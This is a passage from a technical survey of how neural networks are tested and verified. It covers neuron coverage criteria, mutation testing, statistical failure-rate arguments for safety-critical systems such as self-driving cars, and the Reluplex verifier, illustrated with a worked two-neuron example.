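The last term in DeepXplore's formula comes from an answer to the question of when to stop. Code coverage is no use here: ten random inputs executed 100% of the code for every network that Pei and colleagues tried. They proposed counting neurons instead. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* the set of tests and *t* a chosen threshold, then

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

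With the threshold at 0.75, the same ten inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in one of the photograph classifiers. So this measure at least leaves room for further tests to raise the score.

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a network that tells faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Random testing is unlikely to include a clown, but full neuron coverage does not require one either, because a photograph of an ordinary face activates the first neuron and a photograph of a red car activates the second.

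Full coverage can also be reached with very little testing. DeepXplore reached 100% on the digit networks in under eight seconds, starting from nine images, when it left out one type of layer whose neurons were hard to activate. A rule to stop at 100% coverage would have ended testing at that point.

### A fully covered network that fails

A network with two neurons is enough to show what can go wrong. Let ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), the commonest non-linear step in such networks, and let

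$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The requirement is that *g*(*x*) never exceed 0.4. In a single test at *x* = 1, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0.5, so both are active and neuron coverage is 100%. The output is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the test passes. But *g*(*x*) exceeds 0.4 for every *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of the input range, and reaches 0.5 at *x* = 0.5.

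Counting combinations of active neurons does not help, because the tests −1, 0.2 and 1 all pass and cover the only three combinations here (neither neuron, the first alone, or both).

Researchers soon proposed finer criteria, several of them in a 2018 system called DeepGauge. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that measures most of the following:

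| Criterion | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Divide the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into *k* sections, and reach every section |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push each neuron below and above that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Push each neuron above that range |
| Top-*k* coverage | Make each neuron one of the *k* most active in its layer at least once |
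| MC/DC-style coverage | Show that a change in one neuron can by itself change a neuron in the next layer |
| Surprise coverage | Include inputs at many different degrees of unlikeness to the training data |

Suppose that the training data for *g* covered the whole range from −1 to 1. With *k* = 2, the tests −1 and 1 reach all four sections (two for each neuron) and pass. With *k* = 10, some test has to bring the first neuron's output into the section from 0.5 to 0.6, and every such test fails. The finer criterion finds the fault only because 10 is large enough, which a tester cannot know without knowing where the fault is. It also helps that *g* has only one input, so a positive value of the first neuron determines *x*. In an image network, many images give the same neuron the same value, and some may fail while others pass. Boundary coverage is impossible for *g* because no allowed input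 takes either neuron outside its range.

*g* is designed to expose the criteria's weaknesses. Statement coverage can miss faults in ordinary programs too, and testers still find it useful. A coverage criterion is useful in practice if higher coverage tends to go with finding more faults.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

DeepXplore reported three runs on handwritten digits in which turning on the coverage goal raised coverage by one or two percentage points but reduced the number of disagreements found, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues argued that the inputs were more diverse, and that a tester can inflate the count by making tiny changes to one failing input. The second point is fair, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the starting image, which does not establish that the failures had different causes.

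*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the early successes. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, occur almost everywhere in the space that the fine-grained coverage criteria divide up. On this account, testers found the faults by searching for adversarial examples, and coverage contributed little.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of these tests in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples, added a term that rewards coverage, and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three things that a tester might want, and counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

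| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds inputs that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Draws a balanced mix of answers from the network | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Trying to raise coverage can distort a test suite. One study altered 30 images of each digit to raise coverage, and it rose by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images "8", apparently because eights activate more neurons than other digits do. The study also found that DeepXplore and a related tool had turned some driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the right answer.

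This is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing tests. When Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight on coverage, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, and some of that fall may have occurred because an optimiser with two goals does worse at each. They stress that they found a lack of correlation, and do not call neuron coverage useless.

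Other work supports this, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whose title states its conclusion. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) summarise the later studies as showing that higher coverage does not always go with a better model, and that adversarial methods are often more effective. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still presents neuron activity as the way to determine whether inputs have passed through "all possible cases", but this does not work for *g*.

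### Replies from the defenders of coverage

Some defenders accept that the early criteria were too crude and try to improve them. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. Yuan and colleagues (2023) went further with a criterion called NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together, instead of using thresholds and sections.

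Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower a suite's NLC score. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests that produce +10 and −10 give a score of 100, but adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the scores differed by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

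Kim and colleagues defend coverage against a common way of testing it, arguing that coverage and fault-finding are different things. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug covers less code than a large suite that triggers none, and nobody thinks this discredits code coverage. Similarly, a suite of adversarial examples may find many failures while leaving normal operation mostly untested. This argument seems right, and it weakens any study that judges a test suite only by its success at fooling the network. But it does not justify using coverage to decide when to stop testing, because that decision requires some reason to think that few faults remain.

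Another response is to measure coverage of the inputs instead of the neurons. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, note that criteria tied to a network's structure are resource-intensive when developers keep retraining, and that testing gives more assurance when it combines structural and input coverage. One input-coverage method uses a second network to reduce images to a small number of features, then counts which combinations of features the tests include. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It is also closer to what a safety engineer would ask for, since testers can fill a gap such as "no images of cyclists at night". However, it can only count features that the second network has picked out.

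### Mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates a test suite by planting faults in copies of a system and counting how many the suite catches. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if the original passes the test and the mutant fails it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a tester makes two mutants of the earlier example *g* and runs the single test *x* = 1. Changing the weight 2 to 1 gives an output of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4, so the test kills that mutant. Changing the 0.5 inside the second neuron to 0.6 gives an output of 0.2, so that mutant survives, a sign that the suite is too weak. Any test between 0.4 and 0.8 would make the surviving mutant fail. If the tester tries 0.5, the original fails too, which reveals the real fault. If the tester tries 0.7, the original passes with 0.3, the mutant fails with 0.5, and the mutation score reaches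 100% with the real fault still there. Mutation testing therefore gave better guidance than coverage in this case, but it did not guarantee that the tester would find the fault.

Testers can mutate more than the weights of a real learned component. Ben Braiek and Khomh explain in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that a fault may come from the training data, the code, the execution environment or a third-party library. A tool called DeepCrime imitates common developer mistakes and trains a network with each one. Unlike in conventional mutation testing, two networks trained on identical data can differ, so a tester has to train several copies of both the original and the mutant before attributing a difference to the planted fault.

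Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 mutants of an image classifier. The standard test images killed 44 of them. The same images, with adversarial changes too small to alter the original network's answers, killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such altered images make a weaker test suite. This result counts against that assumption, but a difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better. The 57 mutants that survived the standard test images may be the more striking result.

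Some surviving mutants are harmless, however. Xie and colleagues' relations did not detect five nearest-neighbour mutants, but three of these had changes in code that the tests never ran. Leaving those three out raises the score from 19 of 24 to 19 of 21. A mutation score also depends on whether the planted faults resemble real ones, and Kim and colleagues say there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks.

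### Searching for failures in a simulator

Tests of a whole system can go straight for violations of its safety requirement, as Dreossi and colleagues did when they found the orange vehicle that hid the traffic cones. In search-based testing, engineers describe a scene by a list of numbers, such as positions, colours and speeds. A simulator plays the scene, and a program scores how close the system came to breaking the requirement. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects while moving, the score is

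$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(d(t) - d_{\min}\bigr)$$

over the times *t* at which the car is moving. A negative score is a violation. The search program uses the scores so far to choose the next scene, looking for lower and lower values.

The corresponding score for *g* is 0.4 − *g*(*x*). A search can start at *x* = 1, the test that satisfied neuron coverage, and move left in steps of 0.1 as long as the score falls. The score drops from 0.4 by 0.1 at each step and reaches −0.1, a violation, at *x* = 0.5 after five steps. If the search starts at *x* = −0.5 instead, the scores don't indicate which way to move, because *g* is zero all around that point. A search may therefore fail to find a violation only because it started in the wrong place, so engineers run it from many starting points.

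*Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (2021) found four broad groups of validation methods in 90 papers on practical systems: simulation, real-world trials, tests of the model alone and expert opinion. The usefulness of simulation depends on whether failures in the simulator also happen in reality. Search makes this harder to judge because an optimiser favours extreme scenes, where a simulator is most likely to be wrong. It may well find a flaw in how the simulator renders wet roads and record it as a flaw in the car.

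To find out, engineers can restage simulated scenes on a test track, and they need to restage passes as well as failures. Suppose that out of 10,000 simulated scenes the car fails in 100. The engineers restage 20 of the failures, and 12 fail again. They also restage 20 randomly chosen passes, and one fails. At those rates, about 60 of the simulated failures are real, but so are about 495 failures among the scenes that the car passed in simulation. A team that restaged only the failures would conclude that the simulator was too pessimistic, when it was missing most of the danger. (With samples of 20 the estimates are very rough, and one failed pass could easily have been none or three.)

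The F-15 flights were a successful comparison of this sort, but they covered one aircraft and a failure the team had chosen in advance. That is a less demanding test than a set of scenes found by searching for extreme cases.

Even with a perfect simulator, engineers could not use a search for failures to decide when to stop testing. If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 scenes, that does not mean the car would crash in 5% of real traffic scenes, because the program selects scenes that are likely to cause crashes. Nor does finding no crashes mean that the real crash rate is zero. To estimate how often a system fails in use, engineers need tests whose scenes occur about as often as they do on the road.

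## Failure rates: how much evidence a reliability claim needs

A failure rate measures how often a system fails in use. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers ask for its probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when it has to act. A flight controller acts all the time, so they count its failures per hour. For an image classifier, each image can count as a demand.

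Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define the probability of failure per demand as

$$p = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \times Op(x)$$

Here *N*(*x*) is the network's answer to the input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the right answer, and the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The operational profile, *Op*(*x*), gives the probability that *x* is the next input in actual use.

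The same network can have different failure rates for different users. Suppose a road-sign reader misreads one sign in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night. For a driver who sees 10% of signs at night, the failure rate *p* is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. For a delivery driver who sees half of them at night, it is 0.0105.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose that engineers draw *n* demands at random from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. If the demands are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely, so they need

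$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a system passes all *n* tests, its failure probability *p* is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0 and the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. With no errors in 10,000 test cases, the limit on *p* is about 0.0003, or one error in 3,300 cases. A single error would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

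Engineers can use the rule to work out which requirements testing can verify. Pai's limit for the taxiing aircraft was one missed sign in 5,000, so engineers would have to show the system 15,000 signs without a miss, which is a large but feasible data collection. For a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to about 342 years.

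### The argument that testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour.
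2. A period of operation without failure supports predictions about a similar period ahead, and not a much longer one.
3. Nobody can test a system for anything like 10⁹ hours before putting it into service.
4. No other evidence available before service makes up the difference.
5. Therefore nobody can show, before service, that a system meets such a requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Other industries avoid needing such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software was better than 10⁻⁴ per demand, and separate safety mechanisms covered the rest. About 30,000 demands without failure would support a claim of 10⁻⁴. Ashmore (2014), in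 *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

For the second premise, Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

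$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours is one in a million.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. One way around it might be to measure how a program's failure probability falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

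A good development process can also provide evidence. If a method has succeeded on all of its *n* previous projects, and there is no other reason to trust it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8%. Mathematical proofs can do better, but they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected a combination of such evidence to support slightly stronger claims, but not to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

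The argument seems right, and learned components make the fourth premise harder to reject because reviewers cannot inspect their design in the usual way. However, the argument limits only what people can know, since a system may well achieve 10⁻⁹ even if nobody can show it. The safety standards partly acknowledge this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is very difficult to show ultra-high reliability this way.

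### How many miles a self-driving car would have to drive

The best-known application is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a self-driving car would have to cover without causing a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding claims:

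| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

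(The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.)

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". This is convincing for deaths, but much less so for crashes, which are more frequent. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020. Inferring a low death rate from a low crash rate requires the ratio of deaths to crashes to be about the same as for human drivers. That assumption would be wrong for a car that never has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry.

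Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a safety engineers' mailing list, calls the calculation dated and lists what it leaves out. Any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier miles. The human rate varies a lot with conditions and has changed over time (Kalra and Paddock give 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994), and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering figure. Koopman adds that the overall rate can hide concentrated risks, such as a shift of harm from one group of people to another. Most of these objections make the evidence weaker than the mileage suggests. They therefore support Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, but undermine the idea that a company could settle the matter by reaching 275 million miles.

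### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/*n* rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference lets an assessor include that knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate, then updating these probabilities with the test results. If the test produces few or no failures, though, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and hardly anyone can justify a complete set of them.

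Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the test produces no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above *p*, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The confidence after *n* miles is then

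$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

and it reaches 95% at

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p - \varepsilon}$$

In their example, *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. These are the miles required for different starting points:

| Confidence θ before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
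| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The required mileage therefore depends mostly on this starting confidence, θ. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, justifying a θ of 90% from a track record would take eight earlier systems, all known to have met the goal. But the goal is about one death in 9 billion miles, and confirming it by driving would take 27.5 billion miles for just one of those systems.

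Zhao, Salako and colleagues have a better source in mind: simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify conventionally. These are a reasonable basis for some confidence, but whether they justify 90% depends on how often such a subsystem can recognise that the car needs to stop, which may reintroduce the perception problem. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". If one analysis in a hundred is wrong and the true rate for that system is 10⁻⁵, the average rate across all such systems is at least 10⁻⁷, however good the other 99 are.

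The method also requires far more driving if a death occurs. In the example with θ at 90%, one death raises the total required from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. This is because the assessor has to state the lowest possible rate, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal is so safe that a single death is very strong evidence that the car being tested does not meet it. With a lowest rate of 10⁻¹², the requirement falls to about 920 million miles, so the result is uncomfortably dependent on a number that nobody can measure.

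*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a less detailed operating log can lead to a more optimistic conclusion, even when assessors reason as cautiously as they can. The paper considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. After one failure, an assessor whose log records only "failure" can regain 95% confidence with enough further successes. But an assessor with the same prior beliefs and a more detailed log may never regain it, because those beliefs allow for a good monitor that practically never fails in the way observed. The problem goes away if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each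 kind of failure, which requires evidence about each kind.

### Faster tests and rare-event sampling

Another reply to the infeasibility argument is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli give the expected time until the first failure as

$$D \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

where *R* is the time each test takes, *K* is the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, *t* is the length of a mission and *P* is the permitted probability of failure per mission. For a ten-hour mission with *P* = 10⁻⁹, ten inputs a second and a tenth of a second per test, *D* is 1.14 million years. If the system received only one input an hour, *D* would be 31.7 years. They were pessimistic about exploiting this because flight controllers do need about ten inputs a second, and because somebody also has to check each answer.

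Computing power is less of an obstacle now, since a million processors would cut 1.14 million years of testing to just over one. But the test would need 3.6 × 10¹⁴ independent inputs with known answers, and nobody has recorded that many. A simulator can generate them, and Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 36 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. These miles support a reliability claim only if the simulator reproduces dangers that occur once in 100 million real miles, and checking this directly would require driving those miles.

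Engineers can also make the tests more informative by choosing dangerous scenes more often than they occur, and then correcting for the choice. This is importance sampling. If they draw scene *x* with probability *q*(*x*) instead of its real probability *Op*(*x*), they estimate the failure rate as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x_i] \times \frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

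Suppose that one scene in 100,000 has a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van in heavy rain, and that a car fails in 2% of these scenes and in no others. Its failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per scene, so ordinary sampling would find one failure in about 5 million scenes. If the engineers instead run 2,000 tests and use scenes of this kind in half of them, they can expect 20 failures. Each failure is weighted by 10⁻⁵/0.5, the frequency of these scenes in real driving divided by their frequency in the tests. With 20 failures, the estimate is 20 × (10⁻⁵/0.5)/2,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the true rate.

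This greatly reduces the testing needed, but it relies on knowing which scenes are dangerous and how common they are. If heavy rain is ten times as common as the engineers think, the true failure rate is ten times their estimate. If the car also fails in one ordinary scene in a million, the 1,000 ordinary tests will almost certainly miss this, and the true rate will be six times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need validated simulation models or other detailed inputs.

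### Redundancy

If three versions of a program vote, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Butler and Finelli illustrate the appeal of this design with versions that each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ per run, a rate low enough to be useful but high enough for engineers to test. If failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from 0 to about 10⁻².

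Experiments give evidence against independence. In the best-known one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two networks each fail on 10% of a hard 1% of inputs and on nothing else. Each fails once in 1,000 inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million inputs. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is once in 10,000 inputs overall.

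Testing whether versions fail independently raises the original problem again, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

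### Splitting the input space into cells

All the methods so far treat the network as a black box. Zhao, Banks and colleagues suggest using formal verification to learn about many inputs at once. In their illustration, the possible inputs lie along a line. A verifier starts from inputs with known labels and proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each. If these stretches cover 90% of the line and every input is equally likely, *p* is at most 10%. The bound also assumes that the verifier is correct and that the right answer does not change within a stretch. The assessor expresses any doubt about these assumptions as a confidence θ below 100%, and can then start conservative Bayesian inference from the bound.

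Dong and colleagues developed this line of work into a reliability assessment model, which divides the inputs into cells and combines the estimates for them:

$$p = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

where *w*ᵢ is the share of real use that falls in cell *i* and λᵢ is the probability of failure there. One advantage is that if the profile changes, engineers only have to change the weights, as with the day and night signs.

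But dividing the tests among cells adds no evidence. Take ten equally common cells with 1,000 failure-free tests in each. The 3/*n* rule limits each λᵢ to 0.003, so the bound on the weighted sum is also 0.003, ten times the 0.0003 that the same 10,000 tests give when pooled. The method helps only if a few tests or proofs establish how the network behaves throughout a cell. That assumption is plausible for small cells, but images have far too many of them. Classing each pixel of a 28 × 28 image as dark or light gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Real images occupy a tiny part of this space, so most cells don't matter, but engineers need to know which ones do and what their weights are.

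### Video frames and unknown conditions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that demands are independent, but consecutive video frames are not, as Pai acknowledged. A pedestrian detector might make no mistakes on a test set of 100 clips with 100 frames each. If the 10,000 frames were independent, *p* would be at most 0.0003. But if the detector tends to get a whole clip right or a whole clip wrong, the engineers have in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 0.03. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, but a test without errors gives no information about whether errors come in clusters.

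Suppose a detector makes 300 errors in a million frames taken from 1,000 separate scenes. Treating the frames as independent gives an error rate of 0.0003 per frame, with a narrow 95% range of about 0.00027 to 0.00033. But if all 300 errors come from ten seconds of low sun in a single scene, the engineers have seen one failure in 1,000 scenes, and the 95% range for the failure rate per scene runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

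Zhao, Banks and colleagues report a belief that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they call for further study. This seems wrong for video if each frame counts as a demand. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the monitor as a demand, rather than each camera sample, but they accept that independence is still approximate "at best". The safest choice is to count whole scenes or drives, even though the test set then contains far fewer demands.

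*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and finds, surprisingly, that a few failures can allow an assessor's confidence to grow closer to certainty. This is probably because a perfect record would also occur if every test were nearly a copy of the first. A failure followed by successful tests is evidence that the tests are not all alike.

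The rule also assumes that the tests follow the operational profile. If 2% of a car's driving is in snow and the test set has no snow, the tests cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%, no matter how many there are. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this by reporting two probabilities. The first is a lower limit on the chance that the system behaves safely, according to a model built from data in one environment. The second is the probability, given fresh data from a new environment, that the model still covers the system there. A safety engineer can see whether a claim is weak because the system fails too often or because it is in an unfamiliar environment. So far they have tried the method only on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car that must gather speed to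 climb a hill.

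## Formal verification of neural networks

To bound a failure rate, Zhao, Banks and colleagues relied on a program that can prove something about infinitely many inputs at once. Such a program is a verifier. It takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *P*, and its task is to prove

$$P(f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

or to return a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lacks the property. The verifier does not try every input. It reasons from the weights, much as someone can show that *x*² + 1 is always positive without trying every *x*.

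For image classifiers the property is usually local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of a given input. If the network puts an image *x*₀ in class *c*, and *f*ₖ is its score for class *k*, the problem is

$$X = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad P:\; f_c(x) > f_k(x) \text{ for every } k \ne c$$

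With ε = 8/255, the property covers only images in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts as input. The two-neuron network from the discussion of test coverage, *g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) for *x* between −1 and 1, is small enough to show how the main methods work. The property to prove is that *g*(*x*) is never more than 0.6.

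### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

A ReLU neuron is either active, when it passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once someone fixes the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and linear functions are easy to maximise. For *g* there are three cases:

| Active neurons | Inputs | *g*(*x*) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
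| First only | 0 to 0.5 | *x* | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − *x* | 0.5 |

(The second neuron cannot be active on its own.) The true maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

A good method can skip most of these combinations, but probably not on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem quickly.

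The proof turns a list of clauses into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. A clause with the terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ becomes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

For each clause, the network computes a value that equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It then adds these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A verifier that can determine whether any input makes the sum reach that number can therefore solve the 3-SAT problem.

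The inputs still have to be exactly 0 or 1, whereas a network accepts everything in between. Conveniently, *g* can enforce this. Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends, so adding the constraint *g*(*a*) = 0 forces *a* to be 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues use a different expression for this step. As printed it also admits values such as 0.5, but the theorem survives the repair.)

### Reluplex

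NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to do better on networks used in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the input to the ReLU and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits the problem only after repairing the same neuron several times (five, in their experiments), with one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive.

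Reluplex can first check the stricter requirement from the testing example, that *g* never exceed 0.4, by searching for an input where *g* is at least 0.45. It sets the first neuron's output to 0.45, which gives the network the required output. The neuron's input has to match its output, so Reluplex sets *x* to 0.45 as well. The second neuron then receives −0.05 and outputs 0, as it should. These values are all consistent, so Reluplex has found a counterexample, *x* = 0.45, without any splits.

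For the limit of 0.6, the same steps lead to *x* = 0.6. The second neuron must then output 0.1, which lowers *g* to 0.4. Raising the first neuron's output to 0.8 brings *g* back to 0.6, but it also moves *x* to 0.8, which lowers *g* to 0.2. The next repair would need *x* = 1.2, which is out of range, so Reluplex splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, *x* is at most 0.5, and so is *g*. If it is active, *x* is at least 0.5, the first neuron must be active too, and *g* = 1 − *x* is again at most 0.5. In both cases *g* stays below 0.6, which proves the property.

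Reluplex also tightens the range of each variable as it runs, which often settles a neuron's state without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. In a test of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all of them, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and none of four general-purpose logic solvers answered more than two.

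### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified flight hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

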